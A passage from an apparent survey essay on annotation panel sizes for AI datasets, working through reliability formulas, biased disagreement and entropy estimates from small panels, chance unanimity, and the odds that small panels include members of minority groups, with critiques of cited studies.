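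Kohli repeated the draws on DICES, a Google dataset in which people judge whether conversations with a chatbot are safe. Its larger part has 990 conversations with 58 to 75 raters each. Kohli compared the distribution of ratings from a small panel with that of the full pool using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence fell from 0.054 with three raters to 0.031 with five, 0.014 with ten and 0.005 with twenty. The figures were almost the same for a separate set of 350 conversations with over 100 raters each.

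The divergence behaves like a squared error, so quadrupling the panel from five to twenty should reduce it to about a quarter, or 0.008. It fell further because twenty raters are more than a quarter of the pool that supplies the reference. The panel is therefore partly compared with itself, which makes larger panels look closer to population opinion than they are. The problem is minor for panels of three or five.

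Errors on single items matter less for some uses of the data. Kohli also trained language models on the sampled labels and measured how closely their predictions matched people's answers on other items. Training on all 100 labels per item gave a closer match than training on majority labels. Three labels per item gave 81% of that improvement, and ten gave 91%. Kohli attributes this to the measure of fit, which depends mostly on the leading answer's share, and that share can be estimated fairly well from a few labels. Each model was also trained on more than 2,000 items, so sampling errors in opposite directions can partly cancel.

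Rankings of AI systems benefit from averaging over items too. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) ranked systems using random subsets of annotators and compared the results with the ranking from the full set. On MT-Bench, where 65 people judged responses from six models, annotators were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses, and majority voting gave the least stable ranking of the three methods studied. The ranking never changed on ConvAbuse, a set of conversations with 78.4% unanimity, or on QAGS, a test of factual summaries. Bonagiri and colleagues credit the high agreement, but both datasets have only two systems to rank. Perfect stability is fairly easy to get in that case, because the order can change only if the two systems swap places.

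### The reliability of an average

Most projects can't afford 100 labels per item, but they can use the disagreement within their existing panels to estimate how well a second panel would reproduce their results.

The usual measure for numerical ratings is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Let τ be the standard deviation of the population averages across items, and σ the typical standard deviation of people's ratings of one item. The ICC is the share of the variance in individual ratings that comes from real differences between items:

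$$r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

It is also the correlation one would expect between two people who each rate all the items. Averaging K ratings leaves the differences between items alone and divides the variance between people by K. The reliability of the average is therefore:

$$r_K = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/K} = \frac{K r}{1 + (K-1)\,r}$$

The expression on the right is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published in 1910. It predicts the reliability of a panel of any size from the reliability of single ratings. *SCRIBE* (2026) interprets the result as the expected correlation between the averages of two independent groups of K raters.

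In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue that many dataset makers publish averages or majority votes but report how well individual annotators agree, which understates the reliability of the data people use. Wong and Paritosh propose reporting k-rater reliability instead, which is the chance-corrected agreement between aggregated labels from repeated rounds of labelling.

Wong and Paritosh used WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity from 1 to 10. They had the whole set rated twice more on Mechanical Turk, with 13 new ratings per pair each time. They then drew k ratings per pair from each round, averaged them and measured the agreement between the two sets of averages. The agreement was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of thirteen. Putting 0.574 into the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.946 for averages of thirteen. The original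 dataset had only one round of ratings, and its intraclass correlation is 0.590 for one rater and 0.950 for the average of thirteen.

Word similarity is a comparatively easy case. *PainterBench* (2026) cites a collection of more than 11,000 drawings on which single ratings of creativity had a reliability of 0.39. Three experts who rated the safety of AI responses about mental health managed 0.269 in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports only 0.138 for ratings of how safe a place looks in a photograph. The Spearman–Brown formula turns these figures into the following reliabilities:

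| What people rated | 1 rating | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two words | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Creativity of drawings | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Safety of AI responses about mental health | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Apparent safety of places in photographs | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Low reliability also limits what a test of an AI model can show. If a model predicted the population average for every item perfectly, its correlation with the panel averages would be only the square root of their reliability. For the photographs, that limit is about 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.67 with five, so even a perfect model would appear mediocre.

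Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the reliability of single ratings, which describes the labelling process, and the reliability of the average, which describes the finished data. This seems right, because a project can always make the second figure look good by buying more ratings, even if its instructions are confusing. They also acknowledge that there is no known equivalent of the Spearman–Brown formula for majority votes, which matters for much of AI. A project that publishes majority labels has to estimate their reliability by repeating the labelling, or by simulating repeats by resampling the labels it has.

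### Reliable datasets with badly measured items

Reliability measures error relative to the differences between items, so it can be high even if the error on some items is large. For example, a hypothetical dataset might consist of 45% comments that 2% of people each call toxic, 45% that 98% call toxic, and 10% that split people evenly. A single yes/no label would have a reliability of 0.83, and the average of five would have a reliability of 0.96, so a second panel would reproduce the overall pattern almost perfectly. But on each evenly split comment, the average of five labels would have a standard error of 22 percentage points, and the majority vote would be equally likely to go either way. The high overall reliability would not show that the error is largest on the comments people disagree about most.

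In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, nine experts rated 60 pieces of advice from three sources, with an ICC of 0.93 for single ratings. The ICC was lower within each source, where the pieces were more alike in quality. The experts could tell the sources apart much better than they could tell apart two pieces from the same source, so the paper warns against reading 0.93 as strong agreement on every piece.

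Reliability can be low even when people don't disagree wildly. In the study of photographs, people's ratings of the same image had a standard deviation of about one point on a five-point scale. The reliability of 0.138 implies that the images' true averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. The average of five ratings has a standard error of 0.45 points, slightly more than the typical difference between an image's true average and the overall average. Five ratings might be enough to tell whether people find a place very unsafe, but they are too imprecise to rank most of the images.

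For these reasons, a dataset should include both a reliability figure and the standard errors of its item averages. *A dataset of aesthetic appeal ratings for pictograms* includes both. With about 56 ratings per pictogram, its two surveys had reliabilities of 0.925 and 0.911. The median standard error was about 0.15 points on a six-point scale, but would have been about half a point with only five ratings per pictogram.

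A reliability figure can be a poor estimate when there are few items. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?* simulated two groups of raters who judged the same photographs. With few raters and few photographs, the correlation between the groups' averages fell between 0.18 and 0.97 in 95% of the simulations. In the largest design, that range was 0.93 to 0.99.

### Agreement within one pool

All these checks compare a panel with other people from the same pool, so they measure sampling error but not selection bias. If people in the pool are ten percentage points less likely than the country as a whole to call a comment toxic, two very large panels from that pool will agree almost perfectly, but both will be about ten points too low.

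A high correlation doesn't rule out such a gap, even when the comparison includes the right people. If the gap were ten points on every comment, the pool's averages would all be wrong but would still correlate perfectly with the country's.

ChaosNLI's 100 labels per item come from Mechanical Turk workers who passed a screening test, so they may not reflect how other annotators would label the same items. A second panel of 100 shows only that these workers' majority views are mostly reproducible. Jiang and colleagues, who recruited through a different platform, warn that the distribution of labels may change with the pool of annotators.

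If most of a pool of annotators is wrong about an item, a larger panel is more likely to get it wrong, because its majority is more likely to match the pool's. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this effect in the two blocks of items where the target was either very rare or very common. In those blocks, the average annotator was usually wrong about the less common kind of item, and error rates rose as the crowd grew.

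## Why do small panels misjudge how much people disagree?

The share of "toxic" votes in a random panel is right on average, though it can be far off for any one item. If 70% of people would call a comment toxic, the shares from many panels of three average out at 70%. But the disagreement within those panels is too low on average. Labelling more items doesn't correct this, because the error tends to go in the same direction on every item.

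### Why three labels show two thirds of the disagreement

A simple measure of disagreement about a yes/no item is p(1 − p), the variance of individual labels, where p is the share of the population that would answer yes. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 0.25 if the population splits evenly. Twice this number is the chance that two randomly chosen people give different labels. With p = 0.7, the measure is 0.21, so two randomly chosen people disagree 42% of the time.

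Someone who has only a panel would naturally put the panel's own share, written p̂, into the formula. Over many panels, p̂ averages p. The average of p̂² is larger than p², because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Here the variance is the squared standard error, p(1 − p)/K. So the expected result is:

$$E[\hat p(1-\hat p)] = p - \left(p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{K}\right) = \frac{K-1}{K}\,p(1-p)$$

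A single label shows no disagreement. On average, three labels show two thirds of the disagreement and five show four fifths. For the comment above, that means an average of 0.14 with three labels and 0.17 with five, instead of 0.21.

Suppose we draw a label at random from a panel of K annotators, put it back and draw again. With probability 1/K, both draws give the same person's label, which counts as agreement and lowers the measured disagreement. Multiplying the measured disagreement by K/(K − 1) corrects for this, so that only pairs of different people count. Statisticians divide by K − 1 instead of K for the same reason when they estimate a variance from a sample, so the correction also works for numerical ratings.

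Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, prove that the shortfall also occurs with more than two possible answers. They measure ambiguity as the chance that two annotators answer differently, except that a "can't solve" answer counts as ambiguity in itself. If nobody gives that answer, their formula for the expected result has the same factor, (K − 1)/K.

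The correction is exact for averages over many items but nearly useless for a single item. A panel of three is either unanimous, which gives an estimate of 0, or splits two to one, which gives 0.33, higher than any real population could produce. But the correction is needed to compare datasets with different panel sizes. Without it, if two datasets contain equally divisive comments, the one with three labels per item will appear 17% less divisive than the one with five.

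### Why entropy is harder to correct

Many researchers measure disagreement with entropy instead:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of people who choose answer i, and entropy is measured in bits. A yes/no item has an entropy of 1 bit if people split evenly and 0 if they all agree.

Small panels understate entropy too. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives a short proof. The entropy curve is an arch, so the average of its heights at several scattered shares is lower than its height at the average share. Unlike the shortfall in p(1 − p), however, this one isn't a fixed fraction of the truth:

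| Population split | True entropy | Average from 3 labels | Average from 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 1.00 | 0.69 (69%) | 0.83 (83%) |
| 70:30 | 0.88 | 0.58 (66%) | 0.71 (80%) |
| 90:10 | 0.47 | 0.25 (53%) | 0.32 (67%) |
| 99:1 | 0.08 | 0.03 (34%) | 0.04 (44%) |

Choosing the right multiplier requires already knowing the population split, and no other formula can completely remove the bias from an entropy estimate. The expected value of anything computed from K yes/no labels is a polynomial of degree at most K in p, the share of the population that would say yes. The quantity p(1 − p) has degree 2, so two labels are enough to correct it exactly. Entropy can't be corrected this way because it contains a logarithm, which no polynomial reproduces exactly. Schuermann's *Bias Analysis in Entropy Estimation* makes the related point that unbiased estimators exist for whole-number powers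 of p but not for other powers.

The best-known approximate correction, Miller–Madow, adds (M − 1)/(2K), divided by 0.69 to convert it to bits, where M is the number of possible answers. For three yes/no labels this adds 0.24 bits. That is about right for the 90:10 item and slightly too little for the 70:30 item, but the correction also adds 0.24 bits of disagreement to an item on which everyone agrees.

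Bayesian methods start from an assumption about which splits are common, and with few labels that assumption strongly affects the estimate. In an example from Klugmann and Kondermann, 12 people split 10 to 1 to 1 over three answers. The entropy of those shares is 52% of the maximum, but the expected entropy rises to 64% if one assumes beforehand that every possible split is equally likely.

When items have many possible labels, the choice of correction can decide a study's conclusion. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people each. Three labels can show at most 1.58 bits of entropy, even if the population divides evenly over seven emotions, which would be 2.8 bits. Inoshita estimated how much of a classifier's error was unavoidable because people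 disagree about the answer. The estimates ranged from 38%, which would leave the classifier a lot of room to improve, to 103%, which would leave it none, depending on the correction and on how much disagreement was attributed to careless labelling. A figure above 100% is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a warning about the estimate. The paper's only firm claim is that at least 33% of the error was unavoidable.

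### Panels that agree by chance

Suppose 10% of people disagree with the majority about an item. A random panel of three has only majority members 72.9% of the time and only dissenters 0.1% of the time, so 73% of these panels are unanimous. For panels of five, the figure is 59%.

| Share of people who dissent | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
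| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 52% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 30% | 37% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Anyone who keeps only the unanimous items to get clear cases will also keep many that divide people, because five matching labels are weak evidence of consensus. Even if 45% of the population dissented, about 5% of five-person panels would vote unanimously for the majority view.

In a pilot study for ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per item, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy of the new labels was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items that had split three to two. If people divide between two answers, an entropy of 0.31 corresponds to 5% to 10% of them dissenting. Some of that dissent may be carelessness, since ChaosNLI's workers missed the expected answer on about 8% of the easy check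 items.

A unanimous panel also hides its own sampling error, because the standard error formula gives zero when p̂ is 1. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data at hand, has the same problem. In *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame*, Homan, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2022) treat each item's labels as a sample from a larger pool of possible respondents, and point out that resampling a 5–0 vote can only produce another 5–0 vote. Resampling a divided panel also loses disagreement. On average, p̂(1 − p̂) is 80% of the true p(1 − p) for the five original labels, and 80% of that, or 64%, for five labels redrawn from them.

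The effect appears in Homan and colleagues' data. Five people judged whether a label such as "muffin" or "athlete" fitted an image, for each of 6,393 pairs of images and labels. They agreed unanimously on "yes" or "no" for 3,487 pairs. Bootstrapping the labels raised the expected number of unanimous pairs to 3,905. Adding smoothing, which leaves some probability for answers that nobody on a panel gave, lowered it to 2,716. The number of pairs on which "yes" was the most common answer hardly changed (3,576, 3,599 and 3,614).

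Conclusions about disagreement can depend on this choice. Homan and colleagues tested whether people's answers were distributed differently for images that a classifier had accepted than for images it had rejected. The difference was highly significant when they resampled only the items (p = 0.00003) and still significant when they resampled the labels too (p = 0.003), but it was not significant with smoothing (p = 0.3). They concede that they used more smoothing than is usual, although half as much still gave p = 0.18. The right amount depends on how many people would have given the missing answers, which can't be determined from five labels.

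### When a perfect model looks wrong

The disagreement missing within small panels appears as differences between them. For the 70:30 comment, the labels within a panel of five have an average variance of 0.168. The panels' shares vary around the true 70% with a variance of 0.042, and the two variances add up to the full 0.21.

This second part creates the opposite distortion when researchers compare a model's predictions with a panel. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 70% of people will call the comment toxic. A panel of five can only return 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so the model always appears wrong. The average gap between the prediction and the panel's result is 17 percentage points. It is 21 points with three labels, 11 with ten, 8 with 20 and still 4 with 100.

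The gap can even favour a worse model. Against panels of five, a model that predicts 80% for this comment has an average gap of 0.167, while the correct prediction has one of 0.173. Squared gaps avoid this problem. If a model predicts m, the expected squared gap is:

$$E[(m-\hat p)^2] = (m-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

The last term is the same for every model, so the best model still gets the best score on average. But the noise makes good and bad models look more alike. With five labels, the perfect prediction scores 0.042 and a prediction that is ten points off scores 0.052. Subtracting the average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1) from a dataset's average score removes the noise on average, for the reason given earlier, but requires at least two labels per item.

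A claim that models fail to match human opinion therefore needs a baseline, which ChaosNLI's second panels of 100 people provide. Nie and colleagues measured differences with the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The first and second panels were 0.04 to 0.07 apart on average, depending on the part of the dataset. The best language models of 2020 were 0.21 to 0.31 away from the first panel, so sampling error explains little of their failure. The result would have been much less clear with five labels per item, because even a perfect prediction for a 70:30 item is typically 0.15 to 0.18 away from a panel of five, depending on the base of the logarithm.

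A second group of 100 people also has sampling error, so a model that predicted the population's exact split would come closer to the first group than the second group does. Slightly beating the human baseline is therefore not evidence that a model understands people better than they understand each other.

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They conclude that reasoning largely determines which answer comes out on top but does little to match how people divide over the others. Their main results treat ChaosNLI's 100 labels as the true distribution and include no human baseline. The models score 0.072 to 0.083 on the MNLI part. The paper's text calls this measure a divergence, but its appendix gives the formula for the distance. If the scores are distances, the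 models match people almost as well as another 100 people do. If they are divergences, the models are about four times as far away. Divergences seem more likely, because the models' scores before reasoning are close to the divergence that equal probabilities for every answer would give. In that case, the models do fail to match how people divide, but a human baseline is needed to show it.

### Are 20 annotators enough?

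Two groups can disagree sharply with each other while their members agree, and entropy doesn't distinguish this from opinions that are merely spread out. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) study polarization, where opinion has more than one peak. To measure it, they start at the most common rating and move outwards in both directions. If there is only one peak, each rating is no more common than the one before it. Polarization is the largest rise from one rating to the next, divided by the frequency of the most common rating. If 40, 10, 5, 10 and 35% of people choose the ratings 1 to 5, the largest rise is 25 points and the polarization is 25/40, or about 0.63.

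Small panels can exaggerate polarization. Suppose 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people choose ratings 1 to 5, respectively. This distribution has only one peak, so its true polarization is 0. But if three raters choose 2, 3 and 5, the gap at 4 gives the panel the maximum score of 1. About 19% of random three-person panels get that score, and the average across all such panels is 0.30.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also searched each comment's annotators for a group of at least three with no polarization among themselves. In two datasets with five or six labels per comment, some comments had no such group. In DICES, the Google dataset with dozens of raters per conversation, every conversation did. The two researchers suggest that small panels may lack members of some unrecorded group that would explain the disagreement. But the number of raters alone may explain much of the contrast, because on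 a five-point scale, any 11 raters include at least three who gave the same rating, and those three form a group with no polarization.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos drew random samples of three annotators, then four, and so on, 30 times for each size, and measured how much the polarization varied between samples. The variation fell quickly at first, but adding annotators beyond about 20 reduced it only slightly. They conclude that 20 per item are enough. Some variation remained even with the largest samples, which they attribute to noise inherent in the data. They note that only DICES has many labels per item, so the result may not hold for other datasets.

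Their curve is roughly what the square-root rule would produce for almost any quantity. Under that rule, going from three annotators to 20 removes 61% of the original standard error, and going from 20 to 100 removes only another 21%. The remaining 17% could account for at least part of the variation they attribute to the data. The curve also shows only how much the estimates vary, not whether they are too high or too low on average.

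Twenty labels may be enough to estimate some other quantities but not all of them. The estimated entropy of a yes/no item would typically be only about 0.04 bits too low. But the share of "yes" votes on a 70:30 item would still have a standard error of ten percentage points, and 12% of panels would include no one from a 10% minority.

With only a few labels per item, it is hard to identify the items that divide people most. When Kohli drew small panels from ChaosNLI's 100 labels per item, the entropy of three labels correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100. The correlation was 0.74 with ten labels and 0.85 with 20. These figures are somewhat inflated because the small panels were part of the 100. On the other hand, Nie and colleagues deliberately chose items with divided votes for ChaosNLI, and divisive items are probably easier to tell from clear ones in a dataset with plenty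 of both.

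## How likely is a small panel to include someone with the relevant background?

A small panel may include nobody with the background needed to understand an item, as Fleisig and colleagues warned in their 2024 position paper. For example, a comment may contain a slur that few outsiders recognise, or a joke that sounds like an attack to anyone outside the community that tells it. If panels are drawn at random, the chance that one includes nobody with the relevant background is easy to calculate.

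### The chance of including at least one member

Let g be the share of the population that belongs to the relevant group. One randomly chosen person is outside the group with probability 1 − g, and K people chosen independently are all outside it with probability (1 − g)^K. In every other case the panel includes at least one member:

$$P(\text{at least one member}) = 1-(1-g)^K$$

| Group's share of the population | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | People needed for a 95% chance |
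|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 13% | 34% | 50% | 75% | 94% | 22 |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 299 |

A panel of five has only an even chance of including someone from a group that makes up about 13% of the population, as African Americans do in the US. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes 3/g people, where g is the group's share of the population. Combinations of backgrounds are much harder to cover. If 13% of people belong to one group and 5% to another, and membership in one is independent of membership in the other, only 0.65% belong to both. About 3% of five-person panels would include such a person, and a 95% chance would take 460 people.

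The g in the formula is the group's share of the pool the project draws from. If a group makes up 13% of the country but only 7% of the pool, the chance that a panel of five includes someone from the group falls from 50% to 30%.

A dataset can have the right mix of annotators overall and still leave a group out of half its items. If five randomly chosen annotators label each of 1,000 comments, a group that makes up 13% of annotators would supply about 650 of the 5,000 labels, but about 500 comments would have no label from that group. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, make this point about existing datasets of harmful language, where many items have labels only from majority groups. They also note that annotators usually label items in batches. If the same five people label a batch of 20 comments, a group with no member among them misses all 20.

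### One member among five

When a panel of five includes anyone from a 13% group, it includes only one about three quarters of the time. One member can't show what the group thinks. If 80% of the group would call a comment toxic, a randomly chosen member will label it "not toxic" one time in five, and nothing in the panel's labels shows whether that has happened.

The rest of the panel can also outvote a single member of the group. Suppose that only members of the 13% group recognise a slur, and everyone else labels the comment harmless. The chance that at least one annotator recognises it rises from 13% with one annotator to 34% with three and 50% with five. But the chance that a majority recognises it falls from 13% to 5% and then to 2%. Buying more labels therefore makes the majority vote less accurate in this case, and the extra labels help only if someone looks at them individually.

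### What a missing group does to the average

When a panel includes no one from a group, that group's views are missing from the item's labels. The estimate of population opinion also becomes noisier because the number of group members varies from panel to panel, but this effect is usually small.

Suppose 80% of a 13% group would call a comment toxic, compared with 40% of everyone else. The population figure is then 0.13 × 0.8 + 0.87 × 0.4, or 45.2%. With p₁ for the share in the group and p₂ for the share outside it, the variance of individual labels splits into two parts:

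$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{g\,p_1(1-p_1) + (1-g)\,p_2(1-p_2)}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{g(1-g)(p_1-p_2)^2}_{\text{between groups}}$$

The total variance is 0.248, of which 0.230 is within the groups and 0.018 is between them. The difference between the groups therefore accounts for about 7% of the variance, although one group is twice as likely as the other to say "toxic". Even if every member of that group said "toxic", the difference would account for only 16%.

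Balancing a panel by group removes only the sampling error that comes from differences between groups. With 100 labels, taking exactly 13 from the group and 87 from everyone else lowers the standard error from 5.0 percentage points to 4.8. Small panels gain just as little. Panels of five with no member of the group average 40%, which is five points too low, but their results typically vary by about 22 points.

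The makeup of each random panel is little reason to worry when a project is only estimating the population average, but it is a serious problem when the project is studying what the group thinks, because half of the five-person panels contain no information about that.

### How many labels does it take to recover a minority's opinion?

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) studied this problem with simulated annotators. Their statistical model, also called NUTMEG, infers a separate label for each group on each item. It assumes that each group has one true opinion about an item, and that annotators either give their group's opinion or label carelessly. It estimates how careless each annotator is from the pattern of labels. If nobody from a group labelled an item, it infers that group's label using items on which the other groups gave similar answers.

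Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators labelling 500 items with two possible labels. The majority and minority held opposite opinions on 20% of the items, and annotators labelled carelessly 10% of the time on average. The researchers varied the minority's share from 10% to 50% and the number of labels per item from 3 to 15.

When the minority share was 30%, NUTMEG identified the minority's opinion 92% of the time with five labels per item. With a share of 10%, it would have needed more than 15 labels to do as well. The inclusion formula explains much of this difference. About 83% of five-person panels include a member of a 30% minority, but only about 41% include a member of a 10% minority. With 15 labels per item, the chance of including a member of the 10% minority is still only about 80%.

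Giving the minority the majority's true opinion would be right 80% of the time, since the two groups agreed on 80% of the items, so 92% is only a 12-point improvement. The simulation also favors small panels, because careful members of a group always agree with one another and one of them is enough to reveal the whole group's opinion. Real groups are divided, so a project would need several members per item to learn what most of them think. Ivey and colleagues advise covering each group sufficiently instead of simply buying more labels, and that advice would apply even more strongly to real groups.

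### Does a demographic group mark the relevant background?

This assumes that someone knows which group matters. Projects usually have only demographic categories to go on, and often lack even those. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found in their audit that papers often omit annotators' socio-demographic details. In an earlier review of 63 offensive-language datasets, only 12 came with detailed information about their annotators.

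*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) cites that review and introduces POPQUORN, a dataset built to measure how annotators' backgrounds affect labels. Its 1,484 annotators matched the US population on sex, age and race. In one of its four tasks, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, with about nine ratings per comment. Black annotators rated the same comments 0.29 points higher than White annotators on average. People aged 60 to 64 gave higher ratings than younger people, and men and women didn't differ significantly.

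Maurer and colleagues reanalysed these ratings and found that none of the significant demographic effects remained statistically significant. The original analysis accounted for differences in how offensive the comments were, but not in how strict the annotators were. Each annotator rated 50 comments, so one strict person produced 50 high ratings, and the analysis treated them as 50 separate pieces of evidence about that person's group. Giving each annotator a personal baseline left the estimated gap between Black and Asian annotators (the study's reference group) at about 0.18 points, but raised its standard error from 0.045 to 0.16.

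The new estimate is compatible with anything from a slightly negative difference to half a point, so it doesn't show that the groups rate alike. A sample of 262 people is too small to settle the question, however many comments each person rates.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help to predict an individual's labels, using labels from 5,002 people in Kumar and colleagues' collection of toxic comments. Their model learned each annotator's habits from that person's own labels. They then added information about gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and compared the results with a version that shuffled people between groups at random. For women, for example, the accuracy score was 62.2 without group information, 62.3 with it and 62.4 with shuffled groups. None of the differences was significant for any group.

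The title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. The test made it hard for demographics to improve predictions, because the model already had information about how each person labelled other comments. The test also left out race, which Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, found to be the most useful demographic attribute in the same collection. Three facts about an annotator (race, use of social media, and whether they consider toxic posts a problem) predicted ratings as well as the full set of demographic questions. The typical error was 0.79 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.88 for a model given only the comment.

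That improvement is hard to interpret. Adding race alone left the error at 0.88, and adding gender alone raised it to 1.0. An irrelevant attribute shouldn't make a well-trained model so much worse, so differences of about 0.1 may partly reflect chance variation in training.

A later study avoided several of these problems. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets with 2,614 annotators and repeated each test 30 times. The researchers gave a language model each annotator's age, gender, race and education. This improved its predictions when it already had other labels from the same person, but mainly for people whose combination of attributes was unique and therefore identified them individually. The gains were negligible for annotators whose labels the model had never been given.

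*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types*, a 2025 study of social norms, cites a similar result from an analysis of eight datasets, in which attributes such as age, gender, income and political leaning explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

I don't think these results can show that a panel without any Black or gay members has lost nothing, because the results average over all the items in a dataset.

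In the worked example, always guessing "not toxic" would be right about 55% of the time, and knowing each person's group would raise that to 63%. If only one comment in ten divides the groups like this and the rest don't divide them at all, the gain over the whole dataset is less than one percentage point.

Some evidence suggests that group differences depend on the item. Maurer and colleagues analysed four datasets of harmful language and found few effects of demographics alone, but more effects that depended on both the annotator and the text. In POPQUORN, the number of hateful words in a comment affected older annotators' ratings more. In another dataset, women may have given higher ratings to comments containing slurs related to prostitution. These patterns are fragile, however. When Maurer and colleagues split the annotators of one dataset into two similar halves, only about half of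 the effects appeared in both. One apparent effect involving Hindu annotators arose because they happened to receive more comments with slang and misspellings.

Groups can also label very differently even when group differences account for only a small share of the variance. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in sexism labels to differences between tweets, which leaves 8% for demographics and everything else. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator. In the worked example, where group differences account for 7% of the variance, the corresponding ratio is 6.

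### Whose labels does the majority vote match?

If groups label differently, majority votes should match the larger group's labels more often, because its members are the majority on most panels. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, checked this with 1,481 people who had judged whether texts were positive or negative. Each person's agreement with the majority vote, measured by kappa, averaged 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

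The racial gap is small compared with the differences within each group, where scores had a standard deviation of about 0.26. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random Black annotator agrees with the majority vote more closely than a random White annotator about 45% of the time. Around a third of all annotators had very low agreement with the majority vote. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out any group with fewer than 50 annotators, such as people who identified as Middle Eastern, of whom the dataset had only two.

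POPQUORN seems to show a much larger gap. Its comments came from an older dataset that had its own offensiveness scores. White annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with those scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens infer that the original annotators were probably White.

But sampling error could produce most of this difference. In a sample that matches the US population, a comment with nine ratings would typically get six or seven from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. Agreement among all the annotators was 0.29, a rough estimate of the reliability of one rating. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.71 for the average of six ratings. If both groups' true averages matched the old scores equally well, a correlation of 0.66 for six ratings would fall to about 0.42 for one rating and 0.52 for two. A fair comparison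 would use the same number of ratings from each group.

### Recruiting people for their experience

The most direct test is to give the same items to people with and without the relevant background. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* with 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. Each comment got five ratings from African American annotators, five from LGBTQ annotators and five from a control pool of people in neither group.

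Overall, the pools gave very similar ratings. The control pool's odds of rating a comment as more toxic were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's, and didn't differ significantly from the African American pool's. The pools disagreed more on individual comments, in both directions. Each specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point, on a four-point scale, for more than 12% of comments. About 71% of these comments mentioned identity, compared with about half of the comments with equal averages.

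Goyal and colleagues conclude that specialised pools are critical for understanding comments about identity. This is plausible, but two panels of five annotators often differ by chance. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings of two panels from the same pool will differ by at least a point more than 10% of the time. Comments about identity may also divide people within every pool, which would make chance differences larger. A second control panel would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the annotators' backgrounds.

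A small recent experiment suggests that recruiting people with the relevant background may not be enough to change the ratings. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate posts about immigration, religion or gender. They wrote the posts to be ambiguous, so that a reader's background would be especially likely to matter. Half of the annotators had relevant experience, such as having migrated or belonging to a minority religion. These people found the posts more relevant to their own lives, but their harm ratings didn't differ significantly from the other half's.

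Some annotators also had a short conversation with a chatbot about their experiences before they started. They gave higher harm ratings, averaging 3.12 out of 5 compared with 2.78 for those who went straight to labelling, and they agreed with one another less. Munir and colleagues suggest that people don't automatically draw on their experience when they label. They acknowledge that annotators may instead have inferred from the conversation what the researchers wanted to hear, although the lower agreement is some evidence against this. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of recruitment alone.

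### Quotas, targeted assignment and their costs

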